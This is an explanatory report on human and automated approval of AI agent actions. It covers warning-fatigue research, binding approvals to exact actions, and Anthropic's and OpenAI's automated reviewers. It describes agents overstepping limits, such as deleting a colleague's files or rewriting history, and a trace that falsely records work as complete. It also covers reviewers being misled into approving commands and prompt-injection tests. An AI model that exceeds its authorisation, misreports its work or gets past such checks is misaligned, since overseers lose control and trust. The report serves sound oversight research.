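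When participants missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new display (an average of 4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The effect was large (0.85), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so its true size is very uncertain. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green check marks caused the difference. They had built the checklist from the agent's trace, so when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display also showed it as complete.

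The ledger avoids this weakness by using recorded events instead of the agent's account. Its users' confidence also matched their accuracy better than log users' confidence did. But ledger users never saw a false consequence statement, so it is unclear how many reviewers would open the evidence and notice the mistake. Hossain and colleagues propose testing deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries next.

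Reviewers who examine evidence may still examine the wrong evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A dialog might therefore help more if it pointed to the check most likely to prove its claim wrong. For the auditor's email, that check could be for the bookkeeper to open report.csv and see whether it contains totals or individual invoices.

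### Choices beyond yes and no

When the bookkeeper finds a problem, she needs options besides refusal. If an email is fine but its attachment is wrong, refusing stops both. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Their second study also let people answer that they didn't have enough information. When the ledger's verdict is "unknown", a similar button would let the bookkeeper hold a payment until the agent produced the missing invoice.

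The labels also have to match what the software does. The "Needs approval" label did not, because Claude created a draft under that setting without asking. If the bookkeeper uses an edit button to change the amount of a payment before approving it, the system must not run the agent's original version.

### Binding an approval to an action

Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of €1,900 to Miller Ltd, and the system stores only that she approved a payment. The agent could then change the account number or use her approval for a different bill. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. To prevent this, the software has to bind the approval to the exact action, by comparing the request she saw with the one about to run and refusing to run it if they differ.

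*Agenra* (2026) proposes a language for agent permissions in which each permit covers one operation with its exact arguments and can be used only once. A call with any other arguments fails. Using a permit consumes it even if the tool then reports an error. This helps with payments because the connection may drop after the bank has sent the money but before the agent receives confirmation, and a reusable permit could let the agent pay twice.

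Approving the exact arguments is not enough when an argument only names a file, because the file can change after the approval. The bookkeeper might check report.csv, find only totals and approve the email. If the agent then overwrote the file with invoice rows before sending it, the recipient and file name would still match what the bookkeeper approved. Likewise, somebody could change the script that "python3 setup.py" runs without changing the command.

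Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. They tie each approval to a file's exact contents with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from those contents. Changing the file changes the fingerprint and voids the approval. Their record also includes the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the rules then in force.

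In their design, a separate program checks four conditions before an irreversible action runs:

- The steps that the agent actually took passed through the required approval.
- The reviewer decided under the same rules, and the same state of the approval record, that the system fixed at the start.
- The content about to leave is identical to the approved content. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the change and the result, and only the result may go out.
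- Any reused or automated decision has passed its own checks and has a fresh record.

If any condition fails, the program blocks the action. It handles lost connections differently from Agenra, by retrying with an identifier derived from the approval record. A payment service built to check this identifier can recognize the retry as a duplicate.

Like any enforced stop, this check works only if the agent can't make the payment any other way, so only the checking program should hold the firm's bank credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands.

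So far the evidence for their design comes from reconstructed records, not live approvals. The validator accepted sound synthetic plans and rejected those in which an approval was deliberately missing, misplaced or of the wrong type. The researchers also replayed 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance, and reproduced the stored fingerprints wherever the data included them. This shows the method is feasible, but they didn't compare it with an approval system in use.

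Payment protocols similarly bind an approval to the details of a transaction. For an office agent, the main drawback is repeated review, because correcting a typo in an approved reminder voids the approval and brings the dialog back. The agent should therefore finish the document before asking for approval.

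## Why people stop reading warnings, and which designs hold attention

Each volunteer who tested Hossain and colleagues' ledger judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. A bookkeeper might answer 12 requests from her invoice agent in a morning, nearly all of them harmless, and another 12 the next day. Researchers studied how people respond to such repetition long before AI agents existed, because browsers, phones and operating systems have interrupted people with security warnings for decades.

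The older research on warnings covers millions of real decisions, and one experiment followed people for three weeks, so it gives a fair idea of which dialog designs are worth trying. It doesn't transfer directly to approval requests, because those concern a step the agent chose, while a browser warning concerns something the user is doing herself, such as opening a website.

### Browser warnings that most people obey

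A browser shows a full-page warning when a user tries to open a site on a list of those known to spread harmful software (malware) or imitate a genuine site to steal passwords (phishing). The user can leave or click through to the site. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people clicked through in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, using data on 25,405,944 warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013, collected from users who had agreed to share it.

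| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For malware and phishing, these figures are close to a catch rate, because the list so rarely includes a harmless site that almost everyone who clicked through was taking a real risk. People turned back from 77% to 93% of real dangers, depending on the browser and the warning.

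That is much better than security experts expected. In most of the earlier laboratory studies of certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt review, more than half of the participants clicked through. Some of the difference is probably due to design, since several of those studies tested small pop-up windows that browsers later replaced with full pages. The laboratory setting also accounts for some of it. In one study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Most experiments on warnings have this problem to some degree.

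Even in the field, few people looked beyond the main text of a warning. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". People will probably also miss evidence that an approval dialog keeps behind a link, as the ledger does with the recorded events.

### Why people ignored Chrome's certificate warning

A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm who runs a site. The check fails when an attacker intercepts the connection, or when the site's owner has set up the server badly or let the certificate expire, and the browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a mistake. Many people who clicked through a certificate warning were therefore right to do so. Chrome's 70.2% is an approval rate, and the catch rate can't be determined from the data.

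An invoice agent's requests are more like certificate warnings than malware warnings. If 98 of 100 requests are safe, approving is nearly always correct, and the bookkeeper will learn this quickly.

Frequent false alarms may wear down attention. Chrome's most common certificate error, an issuer the browser didn't recognize, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of these. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4%. About half of the decisions on the common error took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but it isn't conclusive, because people may also have had better reasons to ignore the common error. A site that always uses an unrecognized certificate triggers the same warning on every visit, whereas a warning about an expired certificate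 is unexpected.

The click-through rate was 37 points higher in Chrome than in Firefox, a gap that false alarms alone don't explain. Part of it may come from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox saved a user's decision by default and didn't warn her about the same certificate again, while Chrome warned her every time. Suppose she heeds the warning on one badly configured site but visits another nine times, clicking through whenever she is warned. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, or 90%, although she made the same choices. The same distortion would affect a comparison between two agents if one saved "always allow" rules and the other didn't.

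Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates exclude them. If Chrome's users would have turned back at all these sites, the exclusion could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The blocks work like Hossain and colleagues' gate, which stops clear violations without a human decision.

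### Extra clicks, pictures and a better page

The design of the warning page accounts for another part of the gap. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning Chrome users to one of seven pages, the standard one and six experimental ones, for ten days in August 2013. The experiment produced 130,754 warnings.

| Page | Clicked through |
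|---|---|
| Chrome's standard page | 67.9% |
| The same with a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same with a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's page | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's page without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's page in Google's corporate style | 55.8% |

Copying Firefox's warning page cut the rate by about 12 points. Adding pictures had almost no effect. Felt and colleagues had included faces because earlier research found that people behave more considerately when they feel watched. The picture of a criminal had a statistically significant effect, but at 1.4 points it was too small to matter much. Restyling the page didn't help or hurt.

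The three Firefox-style pages required a second click to continue, and 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change the decision. An "Are you sure?" prompt after the approve button would probably stop just as few people from approving a payment.

The real Firefox had one more step, a pop-up window with details of the error, and about 15% of the people who reached it turned back. Felt and colleagues take this as a sign that a more complex step deters more people. Probably few people turned back because of the technical details, since people confirmed between 80% and 88% of the time for every common type of error the window listed.

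The pop-up would lower the rate by another eight points if it had the same effect in Chrome. Felt and colleagues therefore attribute between 12 and 20 of the 37 points to design. They ruled out the picture, the second click and the styling, and suspect the text, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference. Firefox's page avoided jargon, included a section on what to do, and made the safe choice obvious.

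The benefit held steady for all ten days, and people who saw the page more than once clicked through at the same rate. But this was a mild test of repetition. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome installations that displayed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks, whereas an agent can produce four requests in a minute.

### How repetition wears down attention

Most of this research uses a theory of habituation in which people form a mental model of something the first time they see it. When they see it again, they unconsciously compare it with the model, and if the two match, they rely on the model instead of looking closely. The model fades if they don't see the thing for a while, so their attention to it partly recovers.

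Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In the first, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while a device tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 whose appearance changed. Each warning appeared four times a day. The participants rated how severe each warning was, a task meant to keep them engaged.

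Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. The average number of stops fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers' estimates imply that the number fell by about 0.75 between a warning's first and fourth showing on the same day, then rose by about 0.37 overnight. Because people recovered only about half of each day's decline, their attention fell over the week.

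Someone who looks at a warning only briefly might still recognize it and respond correctly, so the second experiment measured decisions. For three weeks, 102 students visited an online app store every weekday, chose three of ten apps, and installed and ranked them on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these four permissions before starting. The research team ran the store and had checked that the apps were safe, but the students believed the store was independent.

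The catch rate, or the share of risky apps that students rejected, began at 87%. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, it was 55% after three weeks. These students saw an average of only about 71 warnings in total, or fewer than five per weekday. An invoice agent that needed approval for every email and payment could send more requests than that in a few days.

The odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high after a break of at least a day from the warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

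This study is the strongest evidence of habituation in the older research, because it combines real devices, ordinary surroundings and several weeks of decisions. The students knew exactly what to refuse, so ignorance can't explain the decline. But nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app, so they may have reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw warnings that changed in appearance also suffered no harm, yet stayed much more careful. This shows that appearance matters, but learned distrust may still have contributed to the decline in both groups.

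A bookkeeper would face both effects. She would also see far fewer dangerous requests than the students, whose warnings listed a forbidden permission more than a third of the time.

### Changing how a warning looks

If habituation happens because a warning matches a remembered model, changing the warning's appearance should slow habituation. Vance and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. In the scanner, some warnings alternated between four variations, which added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow. With each repetition, attention to these warnings declined about a third more slowly than attention to the fixed ones.

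In the app store, 47 of the 102 students saw warnings that varied among 16 designs, half of which were animated. The store rotated through four designs at a time and replaced the set every four days. These students and those with fixed warnings both rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the rates were 76% with varied warnings and 55% with fixed ones, so varying the warnings slowed the decline but did not stop it.

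Varying a warning's appearance is the only remedy in these studies with evidence from weeks of repeated exposure, and it takes the user almost no time. An agent's software could vary the color or layout of payment dialogs while keeping the payee, amount and account number easy to find. People used to changing dialogs might find a forged one harder to recognize, but the experiments didn't examine this.

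### How habituation spreads to new warnings

People can also become habituated to a warning before they see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) studied whether a habit of dismissing routine notifications carries over to security warnings that look similar. The study recruited 600 people online to sort images of Batman into drawings and photographs, and they had to dismiss a small notification about their score after each image.

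Most participants then saw one of four security warnings that were new to the task. Half of them saw it after the first image, before any score notifications. The others saw it after the fifteenth image, when they had already dismissed 14 score notifications. Two of the warnings, a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on, looked much like the score notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs), looked quite different.

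After 14 notifications, acceptance of the location request had risen from about 25% to 46%, making the odds of acceptance 2.6 times as high as at the start. For the add-on, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, and the odds were 1.95 times as high, but this result only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. Acceptance did not change significantly for the two warnings that looked different.

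To check whether participants were clicking through warnings because they were tired, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security warning. People took about as long to dismiss the duck after 14 notifications as at the start, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the cause.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much visual similarity matters. The four warnings also differed in subject, and people accepted the one about saving a program only about 3% of the time at either point. With 60 people in each group, a small increase from that level would be hard to detect. A cleaner test would show the same warning in two styles. The task took about five minutes, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

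Still, the practical advice is easy to follow. Many agents use one style of dialog for everything because designers value a consistent interface. If the bookkeeper approves 50 draft reminders in a box with a blue button, her habit may carry over to the first payment to a new supplier, even though she has never approved such a payment. The dialog for that payment should look different, and few other dialogs should look like it.

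### Making people attend to the key text

Windows displays a security dialog (User Account Control) before it lets a program make major changes to the computer. When the program is new software, the most useful line in the dialog is the publisher's name, because a certificate authority has to vouch for the publisher, while a software maker can call its program anything. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) used an imitation of this dialog to test whether people read the publisher's name, and whether they read it more often if the install button stays disabled until they do something.

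In the first of three experiments, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games came to a site that appeared to need a Microsoft plugin. The installation dialog gave the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros for the o's, for the others. The researchers added various features to the dialog to draw attention to the name, then asked participants to pick the publisher from a list.

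| Dialog | Installed from the genuine publisher | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the fake publisher and couldn't identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Small pop-up with a request to look at the name | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| User must swipe the mouse across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
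| User must retype the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary dialog, the fake publisher name made practically no difference to installations. Several of the other designs cut installations from the fake publisher by almost half, while installations from the genuine one changed little. The improvement over the ordinary dialog was statistically significant for most designs that disabled the button, but not for swiping alone.

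Retyping the publisher's name nearly guaranteed that people knew it, but a third of them still installed the software. Of the 31 people who installed it after retyping "Miicr0s0ft", 23 later identified the fake publisher correctly. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said their antivirus software would protect them. A design that forces attention can make a person see the critical fact, but she still has to understand why it matters. If the bookkeeper has to type "Miller Ltd" before a payment, she will know whom she is paying, but to catch a mistake she must also remember that Miller & Sons did the work.

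Forced attention can also discourage legitimate actions. In the second experiment, 573 people saw a request for either a harmless permission (storing a website cookie) or a dangerous one (access to every file on the computer). Only retyping did significantly better than the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission. Retyping also reduced approval of the harmless permission from 57% to 23%. The groups were small, but a similar drop in an office's payment approvals would leave many legitimate bills unpaid.

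### Whether forced attention survives repetition

The third experiment tested the same features under heavy repetition. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, the highlighted line only counted the dialogs dismissed so far, and the "No" button was disabled. In most groups, the line changed after two and a half minutes to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of the people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. In the groups whose dialogs made people wait, swipe or type, 44% to 74% did.

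The paper's summary describes this as two to three times as many informed decisions, but judging by the published figures, it seems to be three to five times as many as with the ordinary dialog. The yellow-on-black text had done well in the first experiment but was no better than the ordinary dialog here. Purely visual emphasis seems to lose its effect once people are used to it.

Everybody in that experiment had seen many dialogs, so the results couldn't show how much attention each design had lost to repetition. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated the experiment but varied how many dialogs people saw. With ordinary dialogs, more repetition led to a threefold drop in the share of people who responded to the change. Repetition caused no decline for the two designs that made people swipe over or retype the text.

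Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of the follow-up with the original software. The published counts give these shares of people who noticed the change immediately:

| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

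Swiping beat the ordinary dialog in every comparison, but its apparent resistance to repetition did not hold up. In the 2019 replication, the share of participants who noticed the change fell from 55% to 37% after only 20 dialogs. The later participants were also less attentive in general, for reasons that are unclear from the data.

Swiping takes less time with practice. In the 2013 study, people needed a median of 37 seconds the first time, when they had to learn the movement, and under five seconds later. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the lasting delay at three to four seconds per dialog, which would add five to seven minutes to 100 approvals. That delay is modest for payments but irritating for draft reminders. The experiments that found swiping effective covered only minutes of use, so they can't show whether a bookkeeper who swipes across the payee's name every day would still be reading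 it after a month.

### When mistakes cost money

People in most warning experiments lose nothing by ignoring a warning, which may make them look more careless than they would be at work. Busse and colleagues addressed this in a second study with 1,236 people. Participants decided whether to open short messages, each behind a security dialog that named the signer. They could safely open any message signed by the University of Bonn, but had to refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for every correct message they opened, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they opened a wrong one. (The researchers later offered everybody the full amount.)

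The small bonus reduced the share of choices in which people wrongly opened a message by 12 percentage points, and the larger bonus reduced it by 14. With the ordinary dialog, people who had first seen 20 dialogs did 16 points worse than those who had seen one. Swiping removed almost all of this difference, but it did not do so in the same team's exact replication. People who had seen 20 dialogs also saw fewer dangerous messages afterwards, so the 16 points reflect both the repetition of dialogs and the rarity of danger, which normally occur together at work.

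These results suggest that a bookkeeper with the firm's money at stake would be more careful than an unpaid volunteer. But the participants lost their bonus immediately and knew why. The firm might not discover a wrong payment until a supplier complains weeks later, and by then the bookkeeper may not remember the dialog she approved. Even with immediate feedback, participants who had more to lose at their first mistake were only a little more careful afterwards.

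### Waiting for a quiet moment

The remaining remedy changes when the dialog appears rather than the dialog itself. Two tasks that compete for attention interfere with each other, even when both are easy. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues measured how this interference affects security decisions in *More Harm Than Good?* (2016). They taught 24 people which software permissions were malicious, then had them accept or reject permission requests in a brain scanner. In one condition, participants also had to remember a seven-digit code while they decided.

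People gave the wrong response 22.9% of the time when the request interrupted the memory task, but only 8.8% of the time when it came just after they had recalled the code. The lower rate was not significantly different from the 7.4% for people with no other task. During interruptions, there was less activity in the medial temporal lobe, which is involved in retrieving long-term memories, and the people whose activity fell most also had the largest increase in mistakes. People had learned which permissions were dangerous, but the scans suggest they had trouble recalling this while keeping the code in mind.

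The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They showed 856 people a message from Chrome offering to remove unwanted software, at one of nine moments while they used the web. Vance, in *What Does the Brain Tell Us about Usable Security?*, reports how many disregarded it:

| Moment | Disregarded the message |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24% |
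| After a video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When switching to another website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During a video | 79% |
| While copying a confirmation code | 87% |

On average, people disregarded the warning 36% of the time in the five quiet moments and 80% of the time in the four busy ones, although the dialog was identical throughout. This is one of the largest effects in the research on warnings. People disregarded the warning least when they had nothing to do but wait. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an article from the researchers' university, acknowledges that the advice to show warnings at quiet moments sounds like common sense but says that software companies were not following it at the time.

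Agents make the problem worse because their requests will often interrupt another task. The bookkeeper uses an agent so that she can do something else while it works. The software could hold a request until she stops typing or returns to the agent's window, and it should not send a notification to her phone for every draft. A payment due on Friday can wait an hour, and little time is lost if the agent can continue with other work.

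The Chrome experiment showed each participant the message only once, so it can't show whether good timing still helps after many requests. There is no obvious reason for the benefit to wear off, because it depends on the person having free attention, not on the message being new. However, holding requests creates a queue. If the bookkeeper returns to 20 requests and answers them one after another, she does so at a quiet moment but faces the same rapid repetition that dulled attention in the scanner. The software could reduce this risk by letting her approve the routine drafts as a batch and putting the one unusual payment at the top of the queue, in a different-looking dialog.

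## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its form of automated review, the default in Claude Code for its individual and Team plans. To support the decision, the company published a trial comparing auto mode with people answering permission prompts themselves. The trial provides direct evidence on a question that older research on warnings addressed only indirectly.

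### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the trial and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the displayed text had changed.

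The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, so the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

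Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation research predicts such a decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each person would see it. If careless testers clicked through prompts faster, more of them would have reached the fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

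About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue can't explain the low initial catch rate.

### What people approve in their own work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Plans are less frequent than commands and describe the work in ordinary language, and the user probably already has an opinion about how to do the task. Many rejections presumably mean "do it another way" rather than "this is dangerous", so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions. Still, the difference suggests that the bookkeeper might think harder about one list of Friday's payments than about 12 separate dialogs. For the list to work as a safeguard, the software would then have to hold any payment that departs from it.

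Developers' own accounts also suggest that commands get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were almost as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). Careful code review doesn't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

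Developers who knew of the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they can't show that inspecting diffs makes anyone more careful.

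The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A firm that took a bookkeeper's last 100 approvals as evidence that the agent was reliable could be counting actions she approved without properly reviewing them.

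### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model rated severity from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

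Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode. A developer working on a live database may keep manual approval on because the work is risky, and would have more serious accidents even if manual approval were the safer mode. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even if actual harm were the same. The grades also came from a model, which may have misjudged what a user wanted.

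### How much weight the trial can bear

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but no independent group has repeated the trial. Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. He also notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

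The testers had little reason to care about a project that wasn't theirs. In Busse and colleagues' experiment, a cash bonus reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. An improvement of that size would raise the testers' catch rate to less than 30%, still far below auto mode's. People might care more about their own work than about a 50-cent bonus, but the gap is so wide that motivation alone probably wouldn't close it.

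A more serious problem with the comparison is that it leaves out what people know about their own work. Anyone with technical training could in principle recognize the planted commands as dangerous, and auto mode has rules against them. But only someone who knows the suppliers could spot the problem with a payment to Miller Ltd for work by Miller & Sons. Testers in an unfamiliar environment couldn't use this kind of knowledge, so the trial doesn't measure how much it helps.

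Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands each side refused in the trial, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. The best available substitute is an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, in which auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that typical users miss obviously dangerous commands that a model would block, but much weaker evidence of how well a bookkeeper would review payments. This difference matters because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, while noting that its published data covers only Claude Code.

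### What automated review misses

Auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewing model. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do edits to files inside the user's project. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, first go through a fast yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons about it before deciding.

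Anthropic's engineers tested an early version on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. The fast check missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The full process missed 17% but blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full process missed 5.7%.

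In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history. An invoice agent's reviewer could make the same mistake with "sort out the overdue bills".

OpenAI reports similar results for Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. They caution that it does not guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

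Automated review looks strongest against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with permission prompts switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the agents themselves. Review made more difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Willison doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack in which the agent follows a project's instructions to run an ordinary-looking software package that secretly steals data.

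### Limits that the user never stated

Automated review does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went out of bounds, partly because the reviewing model never saw edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did see, it missed 70.3% of those out of bounds and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to a different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory.

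In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the LLM-based reviewers in three products. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't state that limit.

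Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have applied those rules with certainty, and switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limit, the reviewers missed 8–26% of these actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

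These results are excellent for a single sentence, but the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, so it was always correct and complete. A bookkeeper who writes her own limits will forget some. She may remember that the firm is disputing a bill only when she sees the agent about to pay it. A prompt at that moment gives her a chance to stop the payment, which no automated reviewer could give her.

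Two of the remaining weaknesses come from how the reviewers are designed. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little user authorization but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, which shields it from instructions injected there but also hides facts it may need. For example, a command to cancel a job by number doesn't show whose job it is. In a separate test with several models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers given the rules missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

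Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. For the invoice firm, the closest equivalent is a payment. The advice is sensible because a wrong payment is costly and the bookkeeper has information the model lacks. But her review protects the firm only if she is more careful than the testers were.

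### Why the catch rates differ between studies

Other studies found that people approve far fewer dangerous requests than Anthropic's testers did.

| | Anthropic's trial | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, approval for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests approved | 910 of 1,053 (86.4%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid testers | 20 unpaid volunteers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
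| Dangerous requests per person | 1 in a whole session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| What made a request dangerous | An obviously harmful command | It broke the user's stated limit | It went beyond the assigned task |
| What the prompt displayed | A command | A short description | A plain-language description |

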